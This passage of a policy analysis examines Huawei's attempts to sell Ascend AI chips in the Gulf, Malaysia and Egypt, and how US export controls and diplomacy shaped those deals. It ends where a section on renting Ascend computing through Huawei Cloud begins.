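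G42 and Humain also agreed to avoid Huawei. Around 2024, G42 promised to stop buying Chinese equipment and to divest from Chinese companies, including Huawei, which cleared the way for Microsoft to invest $1.5 billion in it. Humain gave its guarantee while waiting for a licence. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, said of buying Huawei equipment, "I will never do that," in Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025), published three weeks before the authorisation.

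These promises bind only two companies, and neither country has cut its ties with Chinese technology suppliers. Lee (2026), in *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*, describes dozens of agreements between Chinese technology companies and Saudi or Emirati partners since 2018, many of them for surveillance and smart cities. The largest with a published value is a $206 million joint venture with the facial recognition company SenseTime. The Gulf states appear to have kept Chinese companies out of the data centres meant for American chips but continued to work with them elsewhere.

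As part of the exchange, the UAE has also pledged to spend $1.4 trillion in the United States. Al Otaiba (2025), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*, lists data centres, energy, chip manufacturing and critical minerals among the sectors receiving Emirati investment. The AI agreement commits the UAE to matching investments in American AI infrastructure.

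### The UAE's new export status

The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) confirms reports that BIS moved the UAE to Country Group A:5 under American export law. Countries in this group can receive many sensitive goods without individual licences. The rule took effect on 10 July 2026 and made the UAE government and BIS-approved companies eligible to receive certain military items, satellites and industrial technology on these terms.

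Chips were a partial exception. BIS had been enforcing its licence requirement for the most advanced chips only in certain country groups and for companies with Chinese parents. Moving the UAE out of those groups would have ended the requirement there, so BIS specifically named the UAE as still subject to it. BIS then exempted a list of approved recipients.

| Recipient in the UAE | Treatment of advanced chips | Limits |
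|---|---|---|
| Government agencies | No licence | Excludes state-owned companies and agencies' contractors |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No licence | Approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS extends it |
| Eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, and their subsidiaries | No licence | No expiry date |
| MGX, a state-backed investment company | Licence required | BIS intends to review applications favourably |
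| Other companies | Licence required | May apply to join the list |

G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by the April deadline or apply again. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that BIS does not define the phrase. The demand is an unusual one for G42, whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser. The law firm also stresses that everyone on the list is still subject to restrictions on particular users and uses, and to General Prohibition 10, the basis of the guidance on Ascend chips.

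The new status gives the UAE government considerable freedom to buy American chips, but the country's leading AI company depends on BIS's continued approval. Saudi Arabia has not received an equivalent upgrade.

### Why Huawei made no known sale

Huawei's offer was small and technically weak, which could explain the lack of Emirati interest even without American pressure. A few thousand Ascend 910B chips would have added almost nothing to a campus the size of Abu Dhabi's, and staff would have had to learn Huawei's software to use them. Emirati institutions showed no interest even in July 2025, when Washington had not approved shipments of American chips for their largest projects.

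The university in Abu Dhabi is a more revealing case, because 3,000 chips would be a substantial cluster for academic research. It may have lacked interest because it thought the 910B was too poor a chip. But it could also expect to use American chips eventually, and buying Ascends would have exposed it to the risks described in BIS's guidance, which names the 910B.

SDAIA's reported interest suggests that the offer was good enough for some buyers. The government agency could have used the 910B for inference, and its talks with Huawei apparently continued after the guidance came out. The evidence is thin because it comes from one anonymous person, but it suggests that the chip's limitations may not fully explain why there was no Saudi sale.

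American supply and pressure better explain the later events in Saudi Arabia. SDAIA was apparently considering Ascends in July, Humain ruled out Huawei in October, and Washington authorised Humain's chips in November. Humain's promise did not legally bind SDAIA, but the Saudi government wanted tens of thousands of Nvidia chips for state-owned Humain and had good reason not to risk the export licence by letting SDAIA buy a few thousand 910Bs.

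American influence had largely closed the UAE market to Huawei before its 2025 offer. G42 had already chosen Microsoft over its Chinese suppliers, and the campus depended on American partners. Even a better Ascend chip would have had trouble competing for G42's business.

American pressure explains less in Thailand and South Korea, where companies could buy American chips without a licence. Huawei had to compete there mainly on price and performance, and it may not have had enough chips to launch in South Korea. Korean companies that do business in the United States would also have to consider the May 2025 guidance, but no evidence has emerged that American officials stopped a particular Korean purchase.

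Both explanations probably apply in Saudi Arabia. Because Huawei was offering so little, Humain could promise to give it up and lose almost nothing, and Washington could obtain that promise without delivering many chips at once. An offer of tens of thousands of 910Cs or 950s to a Gulf buyer still waiting for an American licence would be a firmer test, but Huawei is not known to have made such an offer.

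### Whether Huawei improved the Gulf's terms

The Gulf states could have gained from Huawei's offers without buying anything if American officials feared losing them as customers. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that some officials who supported the Gulf deals saw Huawei's efforts as a reason to act quickly, before the company could secure customers and return with larger shipments.

Other officials drew the opposite conclusion from the same offers. They argued that Nvidia's dominance allowed Washington to demand stronger security conditions, and that the United States could take its time because Huawei could offer only a few thousand older chips. The G42 and Humain authorisations came four months later, with security conditions. The prospect of competition from Huawei sped up the decision little, if at all.

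The Gulf's largest gain came before Huawei's offers became public. In May 2025 the UAE, which had faced a national quota under the Diffusion Rule, reached a deal that reportedly allowed it several times as many chips every year. Technology companies had warned that quotas would drive buyers to China, so fear of a future Chinese supplier may have helped the UAE. It is at least as plausible that the deal happened because a new US president wanted foreign investment and large export deals.

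Promises to avoid Huawei are not clear evidence that it gave the Gulf states bargaining power. Washington wanted G42 to remove Huawei's equipment around 2024, before Huawei was known to be offering Ascends in the Gulf. American officials worried that Chinese companies or the Chinese military might benefit from American technology there, and that worry would have justified the same demand even if Huawei had no AI chips to sell.

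Comparing the two countries also gives little support to the idea that interest in Huawei led to better US export terms. Saudi Arabia was reportedly more open to the 910B than the UAE, yet G42 and Humain received the same authorisation on the same day, and the UAE then obtained the better export status in 2026. In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security justified the change by citing the UAE's defence partnership with the United States, its support during Operation Epic Fury and its efforts to prevent diversion, without mentioning Huawei.

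Critics suspect a different motive for part of that rule. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX had used a digital currency from a company linked to the Trump family to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Senator Elizabeth Warren condemned the rule's favourable treatment of MGX and called for the commerce secretary to testify. The connection does not prove that MGX got better terms because of the investment, but it is another possible influence on the rule, unrelated to Chinese chips.

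Huawei's effect on the security conditions is the hardest to judge. Huawei could have led American negotiators to accept lighter reporting duties or weaker inspections, but this would show up only in the unpublished agreements, not in the chip numbers. On the public evidence, Huawei's offers strengthened the case of officials who already wanted to sell to the Gulf, but no specific concession can be traced to those offers.

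## Malaysia's sovereign AI project

In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system running on Huawei's Ascend chips, but her office retracted the statement a day later. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the government was leaning towards the Ascend 910C for a larger project. Malaysia is not known to have bought Ascend chips on either occasion. Both times, Malaysian companies could usually import Nvidia chips without an American licence, so export controls alone do not explain the interest in Huawei.

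### The May 2025 announcement

On 19 May 2025, six days after BIS issued its guidance on Ascend chips, Malaysia's Communications Ministry launched what it called a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure. Developing Telecoms' *Malaysia launches sovereign AI stack with DeepSeek and Huawei GPUs* reports that the project started with one server with eight Ascend chips, in a cloud run by the Malaysian company Skyvast. Skyvast and the Chinese technology company Leadyo planned to deploy 3,000 chips.

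The deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, presented the project as a national one. In her prepared speech, quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power* (2025), she promised 3,000 units of Huawei's main AI product by 2026, along with a DeepSeek model. Some reports took these units to be servers. At eight chips per server, that would have been 24,000 chips, or 3 percent of the Ascends that Epoch AI estimates Huawei made in 2025. Judging by Skyvast's plan, the total was more likely 3,000 chips, about the size of the orders Huawei sought in the Gulf two months later.

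David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X the next day that "the full Chinese stack is here", meaning Chinese chips and models sold together. He added that the administration was repealing the Diffusion Rule "just in time". BIS had already announced it would not enforce the rule, so the speech cannot have caused that decision, but it gave Sacks an example of the competition he had warned about. The rule would also have restricted American companies in Malaysia. According to SemiAnalysis, Oracle's planned data centres there would have exceeded the rule's 7 percent limit.

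Teo's office retracted her remarks about Huawei the same day Sacks posted, without giving a reason. A Huawei representative said that the company had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia and that the government had bought none (Taipei Times, 2025). *The U.S. is targeting Huawei's AI chips* (Lim, 2025) reports that Huawei repeated this to Fortune. The statement does not explain where the eight chips in the launch server came from, though a reseller could have supplied them.

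The trade ministry then said the project was a private initiative involving Skyvast and Huawei, not part of any intergovernmental agreement or national technology programme. Free Malaysia Today's *Govt not involved in local AI project with Huawei, says ministry* (2025) reports that the ministry promised to respect "all applicable export control laws" and reaffirmed Malaysia's right to set its own policies.

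Skyvast ran the cloud, so the ministry may have been right that Teo had presented a company's plan as a government commitment. But the Communications Ministry had launched the project itself, and a simple misunderstanding would have been easy to explain at the time. American pressure probably sped up the retraction, although Sacks's post is the only direct American response on record from those two days.

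### A cloud for government data

The second project began as a government programme. In its 2026 budget, presented on 10 October 2025, the government allocated 2 billion ringgit to a sovereign AI cloud that the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC) would establish (Chee, 2025, *Budget 2026*). "Sovereign AI" means AI infrastructure that a government wants under its own control, usually inside its borders.

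Malaysia wants the cloud to protect personal data and classified information, including military and intelligence files, from foreign laws. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has complained in particular about the American CLOUD Act, which lets US courts order American technology companies to hand over data they store abroad. He called the law unreasonable but asked, "how does one argue with President Trump?", according to SAYS's *Malaysia Could Become First Country To Choose HUAWEI AI Chips*.

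State-owned Telekom Malaysia won a public tender to operate the project. SoyaCincau's *Malaysia Reportedly Eyeing Huawei Chips for RM2 Billion Sovereign AI Push* (2026) notes that the company uses Huawei equipment in its cloud network but Nvidia chips for its existing AI service. Huawei also signed a memorandum with the government's National Cyber Security Agency in July 2026 on cryptography and the use of AI in defence networks, according to *Huawei Inks Deal for Crypto Tools and Infrastructure Build-out with Malaysian Government* (2026). Anwar attended the signing.

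On 7 September 2026, Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous sources, that Malaysia was "seriously evaluating" Huawei's 910C hardware as the backbone of the project, then worth about $494 million (Deccan Chronicle, *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning*, 2026). The next day, *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* (Wang, 2026) reported that the government had chosen an operator but no chip supplier, and that the number of chips was unclear.

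The government was also considering another tender in which Nvidia and its American rival AMD could compete. Officials from Malaysia's National Security Council planned to visit Washington later that month to discuss American objections. These plans suggest that Malaysia preferred Huawei in early September but was still willing to consider a better offer.

### Washington's offer

Anwar and Trump announced on 18 November 2026 that their countries would cooperate on Malaysia's sovereign AI cloud. The United States offered $50 million, about a tenth of the project's budget, along with technical assistance and training, according to Morningstar's *U.S. Offers $50 Million to Support Malaysia's Sovereign AI Cloud Initiative* (2026).

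The two governments described the arrangement differently. The White House announced that an unnamed US consortium would build a sovereign cloud for the Malaysian government. *‘Whoever wins SI wins’* (Stan, 2026) links the deal to the administration's programme to export American AI and notes that several technology deals from Trump's Asian trip were intentions or offers rather than signed contracts.

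MCMC made a weaker commitment, saying that Malaysia would decide on the design, procurement and operation of the cloud and that American companies might take part. Astro Awani's *Malaysia, AS berhasrat jalin kerjasama sokong pembangunan Awan AI Berdaulat Malaysia* (roughly, "Malaysia and the US intend to cooperate on Malaysia's sovereign AI cloud") adds that these companies would have to follow Malaysian procurement rules, meet technical and security requirements and sign the relevant agreements. The two governments had yet to agree on the terms and scope of the $50 million.

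As of early December 2026, Malaysia is not known to have awarded the chip contract. By MCMC's account, Huawei could still win it, but the American offer makes that less likely, because the United States is very unlikely to help pay for a system built on chips it has told the world to avoid.

The Huawei report may have helped Malaysia obtain the offer, which came ten weeks later, but Washington was selling such systems in the region anyway. The Philippines, an American treaty ally, received a similar promise of a sovereign cloud during the same trip.

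### What Malaysia could lose

Malaysia's data-centre industry depends heavily on American chips. It is far larger than the sovereign cloud, whose 2 billion ringgit is less than 2 percent of the data-centre and cloud investment that Mustaffa reports for the first nine months of 2026. The Business Times' *US, Malaysia to strengthen sovereign AI cloud development* (2026) reports that 55 of the country's 117 approved data centres were operating in November. Many of the other 62 still need chips, and since the November 2026 rule, any operator without an American parent needs a BIS licence to get them from Nvidia.

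American officials could do serious damage without announcing a penalty, simply by processing these licences slowly. Lenders might withdraw before BIS refused any. Teoh (2026) reports in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that, according to bankers in mid-November, about half of all financing deals for upcoming data centres in Malaysia had stalled. The immediate causes, a smuggling investigation and the prospect of new American controls, had nothing to do with Ascend chips, but the reaction shows how quickly money can leave the sector when access to Nvidia chips is in doubt.

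Telekom Malaysia would be particularly exposed to the legal risk of buying Ascends, because it would operate them and already relies on Nvidia for its own AI service.

Malaysia has also made commitments to Washington. Since 14 July 2025 its trade ministry has required a permit to export, transship or transit high-performance American AI chips, and companies must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. The government is not known to have withdrawn this rule, and its recent measures go further. On 24 November 2026 it was advising data centres not to host or serve seven companies on an American blacklist, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026).

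The permit rule covers American chips that leave the country, so it does not prevent Malaysia from importing Ascend chips. Malaysia could enforce the rule strictly while running its own cloud on Huawei hardware. Buying Ascends might still reduce the goodwill the government has earned through this enforcement, which matters when BIS decides on licences case by case.

The October 2025 trade agreement is more relevant to a purchase. *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, a fact sheet from the Office of the US Trade Representative, describes it as legally binding. The agreement's security provisions commit Malaysia to align with American export controls and to ensure that Malaysian companies do not undermine them. If BIS is right that making the 910C violated American law, Washington could argue that a purchase by Telekom Malaysia would breach this commitment.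 Malaysia could reply that the BIS guidance is an interpretation of American law that no court has tested against a foreign buyer. The State Department cited the agreement in September 2026 in response to the Huawei reports, so Washington evidently still considered it current.

### What Malaysia could gain

The project's stated purpose is control over data, which depends more on who operates the cloud than on who supplies its chips, so Malaysia could achieve most of it without Huawei. The CLOUD Act applies to service providers under American jurisdiction that have data in their "possession, custody, or control", and using Nvidia chips does not by itself bring a data centre under the act. MCMC used almost the same words in November when it promised that the cloud's data would remain in Malaysia's possession, custody and control.

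| Arrangement | Exposure to American data orders | American chip licence |
|---|---|---|
| Telekom Malaysia runs Ascend chips | Probably low | Required if BIS is right about its authority, but Huawei could deliver without one |
| Telekom Malaysia runs Nvidia or AMD chips | Probably low | Required since November 2026 |
| An American company runs Nvidia or AMD chips | High | Usually not required if the exporter files reports |

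The November rule therefore favours the arrangement that worries Anwar most. The consortium announced by the White House would best serve Malaysia's aims by building the system and handing it over, but BIS would probably have to license that transfer as well.

Huawei chips would reduce Malaysia's dependence on American permission, but it would then rely on a Chinese company for repairs and software updates. American officials argue that an untrusted supplier endangers sensitive data. Malaysian engineers could reduce the risk by controlling Huawei's access to the system, but they would need considerable skill to run it without the company's help.

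Price may be a stronger argument for Huawei. Semafor's *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips despite US warnings* (2026) refers to the company's "steep discounts" during a global memory shortage that could last until 2030. The price Huawei quoted to Malaysia is not public, but it is possible to estimate how low it would have to be. The 910C has 3.2 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, and Nvidia's B300 has 8. At the $40,000 that Epoch AI assumes for a B300, the two chips offer equal bandwidth per dollar when a 910C costs

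40,000 × 3.2 ÷ 8 = $16,000.

Huawei could plausibly charge less than that, since its expected chip revenue for 2026 averages about $8,000 per Ascend, including cheaper models. The comparison leaves out electricity, networking and the work of adapting software, and including them would mostly favour Nvidia.

Huawei's advantage in availability is doubtful because its chips are in short supply in China. If Malaysia spent half its budget on 910Cs at $16,000 each, it would buy about 15,000, or 3.6 percent of the 430,000 that Epoch AI estimates Huawei can make in 2026. Huawei could supply that many to an important foreign customer by making Chinese buyers wait. But 910C production depends on a dwindling stock of foreign memory, so Malaysia might have to buy a different Huawei chip when it wanted to expand.

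Malaysia also has a political reason to consider both suppliers. Its data-centre industry gives the United States great influence over its economy, and using a Chinese system for government data would reduce that influence somewhat. Anwar has said that Malaysia does not want merely to consume foreign technology. Buying from Huawei would not by itself make Malaysia more than a consumer, but competition between the two powers could help it demand more training and local participation from whichever one it chose.

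### A "purely commercial" decision

The Malaysian government regards the choice of chips as purely commercial, according to one person who described its discussions to Bloomberg. Anwar's office did not respond to Bloomberg's questions, so this is not an official position. The view suits a government that wants good relations with both the United States and China.

If Telekom Malaysia chose Huawei because its bid was cheapest, Anwar could present the purchase as a company's procurement decision, as the trade ministry did with Skyvast's plan in 2025, without having to declare that he rejected American export law. If Nvidia won a tender on performance, Malaysia could likewise tell Beijing that it had chosen the better product. That explanation would be useful because Chinese law allows penalties against companies that help implement American restrictions, and Telekom Malaysia depends on Huawei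 for parts of its network.

The description of the deal as an ordinary commercial purchase is only partly convincing. Price and performance matter, and Telekom Malaysia has to run whatever it buys. But an ordinary commercial purchase would not require the National Security Council to visit Washington, and Malaysia is paying for this cloud largely to keep state secrets away from foreign governments. A slightly cheaper bid would also be a weak reason to endanger licences for an industry worth many times as much.

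### What a purchase would prove

If Malaysia bought 910Cs, the purchase would show that the May 2025 guidance had failed to deter a government whose economy has a great deal to lose. Most other potential buyers have smaller industries built on American chips, so they would have less to fear. The Malaysian government's interest in the 910C in 2026, sixteen months after BIS named that model, already shows that officials had not ruled it out because of the warning.

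A government purchase of Ascend chips would be weaker evidence that private companies would buy them. The Malaysian government can negotiate with Washington over trade and security, and it can give Telekom Malaysia political support if BIS objects. A data-centre operator in Johor with American customers and a bank loan has no such protection. Even with one government cloud running on Ascend chips, most of the country's computing would still use American chips, so Malaysia would be far from joining a Chinese supply bloc.

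How other governments interpreted the purchase would depend on the US response. If BIS penalised Telekom Malaysia, they might conclude that Malaysia had made a serious mistake, and the guidance could deter them more than before. If BIS did nothing, buyers elsewhere could reasonably treat the warning as negotiable. American officials might also quietly tolerate the purchase in return for tighter enforcement against smuggling, in which case outsiders would have trouble telling whether Malaysia had ignored the warning or negotiated an exception.

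A decision to choose an American supplier would be even harder to interpret, because Malaysia might have feared penalties, wanted the $50 million, preferred Nvidia's software or discovered that Huawei could not deliver. The 2025 retraction is somewhat better evidence that American warnings matter, because it came within a day and before Washington had offered any money for the project. But Malaysia gave up only a plan for 3,000 chips, which the trade ministry said had never belonged to the government.

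## Egypt's tender for government AI data centres

On 26 August 2026, Bloomberg reported that Huawei had bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government. The US State Department was already asking American companies about a competing bid. A sale would have been the first known export of Ascend chips. As of early December, Egypt is not known to have chosen a supplier.

### Huawei's bid

Huawei offered Egypt 2,008 chips, according to Stan (2026) in *Huawei bid to build Egypt’s AI data centres, and Washington is scrambling*. Of these, 1,408 from the Ascend 950 series would form a cloud for training AI models. The other 600, either 950s or older 910Bs, would run trained models in two inference clusters. Huawei proposed to finish the work in 12 months.

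The training chip Huawei offered was the 950DT, the version of the 950 with faster memory. This was a much better offer than the Gulf states had in 2025, when Huawei would export only the 910B. But Huawei had not yet released the 950DT. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* gives the planned release date as the last quarter of 2026.

The order would take about 0.13 percent of the 1.5 million Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei could therefore fill it with little effect on Chinese customers, despite the shortages that led the company to shelve its global rollout in September.

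Egypt has not disclosed the value of the bid, according to Alhurra's *Xi Visits Cairo Amid a U.S.-China AI Contest*. If each 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the chips alone would cost about $40 million.

Huawei also has experience in Egypt, having run a cloud region in Cairo since 2024. A cloud region is a group of data centres that sells computing over the internet. The company has said it will invest $300 million in the country within five years. Egyptian officials want the information and communications sector to reach 7.7 percent of GDP by 2030, and the government launched its own language model, Karnak, in February 2026.

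### Military and surveillance uses

The Egyptian government would use the data centres for its military, surveillance and other public services, according to the documents and people Bloomberg cited. Huawei's partner in the bid is iFlytek, a Chinese company best known for speech recognition. Alhurra reports that iFlytek would supply technology to identify people and vehicles by checking them against national databases, along with surveillance systems for whole urban areas.

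theCUBE Research's *Sovereignty just acquired a pyramid-shaped target*, by an analyst who sells assessments of such projects, adds that the 102-page proposal would connect the system to Egypt's civil registry. One slide carries the insignia of China's Ministry of Public Security, which oversees the police. Huawei and iFlytek may have been offering Egypt something that Chinese police already use, though an emblem on a slide is thin evidence of that.

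These uses make the small number of chips more significant, because models that recognise faces or number plates are usually much smaller than those behind chatbots. A few hundred chips can process video from many cameras.

They also make the choice of operator important. theCUBE Research says Huawei and iFlytek proposed to run the system themselves. Mohamed Magdy, a cybersecurity consultant, pointed out to Alhurra that keeping servers in Egypt does not give Egyptians control of the software, encryption keys and updates. Egypt's new data protection law would offer citizens little help, because it exempts national security bodies.

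Huawei and iFlytek are on the US Entity List, and the May 2025 guidance covers both chips in the bid. BIS would struggle to punish an Egyptian ministry for using them, but Egypt receives American military assistance, which gives Washington other ways to object.

### Why the order equals a few hundred Nvidia chips

Stan puts the capability of all 2,008 chips at roughly that of a few hundred top Nvidia processors in typical training. Published specifications give a similar answer. A 950DT performs about 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, and Nvidia's B300 performs 13,500 trillion, so Huawei's order would match

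2,008 × 2,000 ÷ 13,500 ≈ 300 B300s.

Nvidia sells these chips in racks of 72, so just over four racks would provide the same peak speed. The total would be slightly lower if Huawei supplied 910Bs for the inference clusters.

Huawei's offer looks better for inference that depends on memory bandwidth. A 950DT has half the memory bandwidth of a B300, so 2,008 of them would have as much as about 1,000 B300s.

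Even so, the "training cloud" could not train a leading model. Its 1,408 chips are equivalent to about 700 H100s, which would take more than 20 years at peak speed to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's. The government could more plausibly use the chips to adapt existing models, such as to Egyptian Arabic or to its own records. Mohamed Azzam, a technology management specialist also interviewed by Alhurra, called the project an initial step that could support medium-sized government and business applications.

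### The American counter-bid

After learning of Huawei's proposal, the State Department contacted Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft about forming a consortium. Some later accounts describe this as a rival offer, but at the end of August Alhurra could not establish whether the Americans had formally submitted one. No terms have become public since.

An American consortium could have offered faster chips and software that many more engineers know. Federal agencies could have added loans and guarantees under the American AI Exports Program. The chips would have needed a BIS licence, as shipments to Egypt have since 2023, but a bid that the State Department had organised would presumably have had a good chance of getting one.

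The consortium would have had a weak commercial incentive. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $40,000 per B300, matching the arithmetic throughput in Huawei's bid would take about $12 million worth of Nvidia chips, and matching its memory bandwidth about $40 million. Nvidia, which will make almost 6 million AI chips in 2026, would have little reason to negotiate with two competitors, the State Department, and several Egyptian agencies for either sum unless it expected larger orders to follow. The intended uses may also have deterred the companies, since few American executives would want to explain to Congress why they had equipped a system for tracking a foreign population.

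The State Department was also starting late. American technology diplomacy in the region had concentrated on Saudi Arabia and the UAE, and Huawei already had a complete proposal with a delivery schedule. At the time of Xi's visit, theCUBE Research noted that the American export programme had yet to produce a deal. It also cited Microsoft's $1 billion project in Kenya, which failed in May 2026 because the country lacked the power infrastructure. Egypt had rolling blackouts in 2023 and 2024, so any bidder would need a convincing plan for electricity, though at Huawei's scale the problem would be modest. Four or five Nvidia racks draw well under a megawatt before cooling. The Ascends would need more than that, but far less than a commercial AI campus.

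### Xi Jinping's visit

Chinese President Xi Jinping arrived in Cairo on 1 September, six days after the Bloomberg report, for his first visit to Egypt in a decade. The visit mainly marked the seventieth anniversary of diplomatic relations. Hamzawy (2026), in *The Two Key Takeaways From Xi’s Egypt Visit*, considers turmoil in the Middle East the real motive for the two countries' closer partnership.

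The joint statement of 2 September, published by the Egyptian Presidency as the *Egypt-China Joint Communiqué on the Further Deepening of their Comprehensive Strategic Partnership* (2026), commits the two countries to expanding cooperation in cloud computing, data centres, semiconductors and cybersecurity. They also agreed to encourage joint projects between their companies in AI and other fields. Egypt praised China's initiative to create a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The statement does not mention Huawei or the tender.

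Accounts differ on whether China and Egypt signed anything specific on AI. China Daily's *Xi leaves Egypt after state visit* (2026) lists AI among the subjects of the documents signed in front of the two presidents. AFP, carried by The Peninsula, reported that the presidents agreed to expand cooperation on AI and technology but signed no concrete agreements. Both could be right if the AI document was a general memorandum. According to *China and Egypt Expand Their Economic and Security Partnership* (2026), from Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service, the presidents watched the signing of five agreements and memorandums, while agencies and companies signed more than 20 other documents in fields such as technology and the digital economy. None of these documents is known to be a contract for Ascend chips.

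The visit may have helped Huawei indirectly through finance. The two presidents welcomed a renewed and larger currency swap, which lets Egypt's central bank exchange Egyptian pounds for yuan to pay for Chinese imports without spending scarce dollars. Egypt has more than $165 billion of external debt, and theCUBE Research argues that an American bid in dollars could not compete without cheap loans.

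That argument is stronger for a large project than for this one. If the chips cost around $40 million, they would be a small part of the $500 million to $860 million that theCUBE Research itself says Egypt plans to invest each year. Finance would matter more if the government later wanted ten times as many chips, or if buying the first system committed it to years of payments for maintenance and software.

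### The Nvidia data centre

On 8 September, less than a week after Xi left, Vodafone Business, the Egyptian company Elsewedy Electric, and Cassava Technologies, Nvidia's main partner in Africa, signed an agreement in Cairo to create Africa Data Centers Egypt. The next day, Egypt's communications minister, Raafat Hindi, announced a 200-megawatt, $1 billion AI data centre with Nvidia technology. Estado de Minas' *Egito pretende construir centro de dados de IA de US$ 1 bilhão* (2026) (roughly, "Egypt plans to build $1 billion AI data centre") names the same three companies as partners in the $1 billion facility, so the agreement and the announcement concern the same project.

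Some of the confusion comes from how the partners divided the work. Tanner reports in *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy Electric form Africa Data Centers Egypt* that Vodafone and Cassava signed a separate agreement the same day for an "AI factory" that will use Nvidia chips and form part of the larger project. According to Williams (2026), in *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy sign $1bn deal for Egypt AI data centre*, Cassava will run the data centres and rent out GPUs, Vodafone will provide cloud services and bring in business customers, and Elsewedy will handle power and construction.

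The headline figures are a distant goal, and the first phase is 20 megawatts and $200 million over three years. If Nvidia's GB300 servers used all of that power, they would contain about 10,000 chips, with more than 30 times the arithmetic capacity of Huawei's bid. But at $40,000 each, those chips would cost $400 million, twice the budget for the whole phase. The partners must be planning to install fewer or cheaper chips at first, or expect someone else to pay for them. The same problem applies to the full 200 megawatts, which could power about $4 billion worth of chips.

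Hindi had also met the company Heka Data and a group of American data-centre developers on 3 September to discuss a third project, a hub for large data centres and AI. Business Today Egypt's *Egypt explores major data center, AI hub with US consortium* (2026) describes the plans as exploratory. The developers are unnamed, and nothing connects them to the consortium that the State Department wanted to form for the tender.

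| Project | Companies | Size | Main purpose | Last known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government tender | Huawei and iFlytek; possible American rival bid | 2,008 Ascend chips in Huawei's bid | Military, surveillance and public services | No known award |
| Africa Data Centers Egypt | Vodafone Business, Cassava and Elsewedy | 20 megawatts, later 200 | Cloud and AI services for customers in Egypt | Agreements signed on 8 September |
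| Heka Data hub | Heka Data and American developers | Under discussion | Large data centres and AI | Talks on 3 September |

Africa Data Centers Egypt is not known to have replaced the government tender. Its partners expect to attract foreign investment and sell computing to customers, while the tender was for systems the government would use for its own sensitive work. On the day of the signing, Thompson (2026) wrote that Egypt had not yet announced a decision on Huawei's bid. Lee presents the Nvidia project as a victory for Washington but does not report that Huawei lost the bid. The government could still cancel the tender and rent GPUs from the new company, or use both.

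The State Department probably did not create the Nvidia project either, since three companies are unlikely to have agreed on a data-centre venture of this size in the 13 days after Bloomberg's report. American companies were also interested in Egypt before the bid became public. Arab Finance's *AWS eyes broader expansion in Egypt’s AI, cloud computing infrastructure* (2026) reports that Hindi discussed specialised infrastructure for AI models with Amazon Web Services in May. Xi's visit may have influenced when the partners signed, or how prominently the minister announced the project.

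### Denial, competition and bargaining

The United States is not known to have refused Egypt any chips, so Egypt's interest in Huawei is not clear evidence that withholding American chips has failed. According to theCUBE Research, the licence requirement had not been much of an obstacle, since American companies sold few chips there anyway. Huawei was filling a gap left more by American inattention than by refused licences.

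The licence requirement may still have made Huawei more attractive, since Azzam thinks Huawei's chips may be easier to get than American ones. The Diffusion Rule would have been more generous if BIS had enforced it, because its exemption for small orders would have covered 300 B300s even after adjusting for their greater speed. *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race* (Adeli, 2026) contrasts that rule's fixed tiers with the individually negotiated access the UAE now has, and argues that Egypt does not yet fit either approach.

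If Huawei delivers, it will undermine some aims of American policy more than others. A system equivalent to 1,000 H100s is too small to affect who can train frontier models, but it would let the Egyptian military and police run AI on a useful scale without accepting American conditions on security, reporting or use. theCUBE Research argues that the American consortium would not have restricted surveillance either, which is possible but hard to judge without a published bid. If so, an American win would have kept Huawei out without changing what the government did with the chips.

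The argument that Egypt benefits from competition between suppliers rests on the State Department's quick reaction. Huawei's bid drew the attention of US officials who had been focused on the Gulf, and Egyptian ministers had more American companies to talk to in September than would be expected from the tender alone. But competition should eventually get the buyer a better offer, and Huawei's is still the only detailed proposal known for this tender.

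Egypt has long dealt with several powers at once. The Belfer Center (2026) summarises its diplomacy as "strategic partnership without strategic alignment". Hamzawy expects Egypt to keep diversifying its partners, including in military technology, without depending on a single superpower. Egypt signed an AI cooperation statement with China and announced an Nvidia data centre a week later, which fits that pattern.

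It is less clear that Egyptian officials used Huawei's bid as leverage with Washington. Nobody has shown that they leaked the proposal or asked for American concessions in return for rejecting it. If they did, they have gained little so far. Malaysia received a public offer of $50 million ten weeks after reports of its interest in Huawei. No comparable offer to Egypt is publicly known, and BIS restored its licence requirement in November. The Nvidia project, whose three partners are not American, will need licences.

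Of the three explanations, the one that best fits the evidence is that Egypt was keeping its options open, which it could have done without planning a bidding war. This may also explain why small bids are useful to Huawei. The company offered about a thousandth of its annual output, and American diplomats had to approach three of the world's largest technology companies in response. Huawei could repeat this in many countries at little cost. But the effect depends on American officials and foreign buyers believing that Huawei will deliver, and they will have less reason to do so if the Egyptian bid, like the 2025 offers, leads to no known shipment.

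## Ascend computing sold abroad through the cloud

Foreign customers can use Huawei's Ascend chips without importing them. Huawei Cloud runs the chips in a data centre and rents them out over the internet. On 30 November 2026, it opened a service based on Huawei's newest chips, the Ascend 950 series, to customers outside China. About two months earlier, Huawei had shelved its plans to sell AI chips worldwide because it could not make enough for China.

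### Two ways to rent

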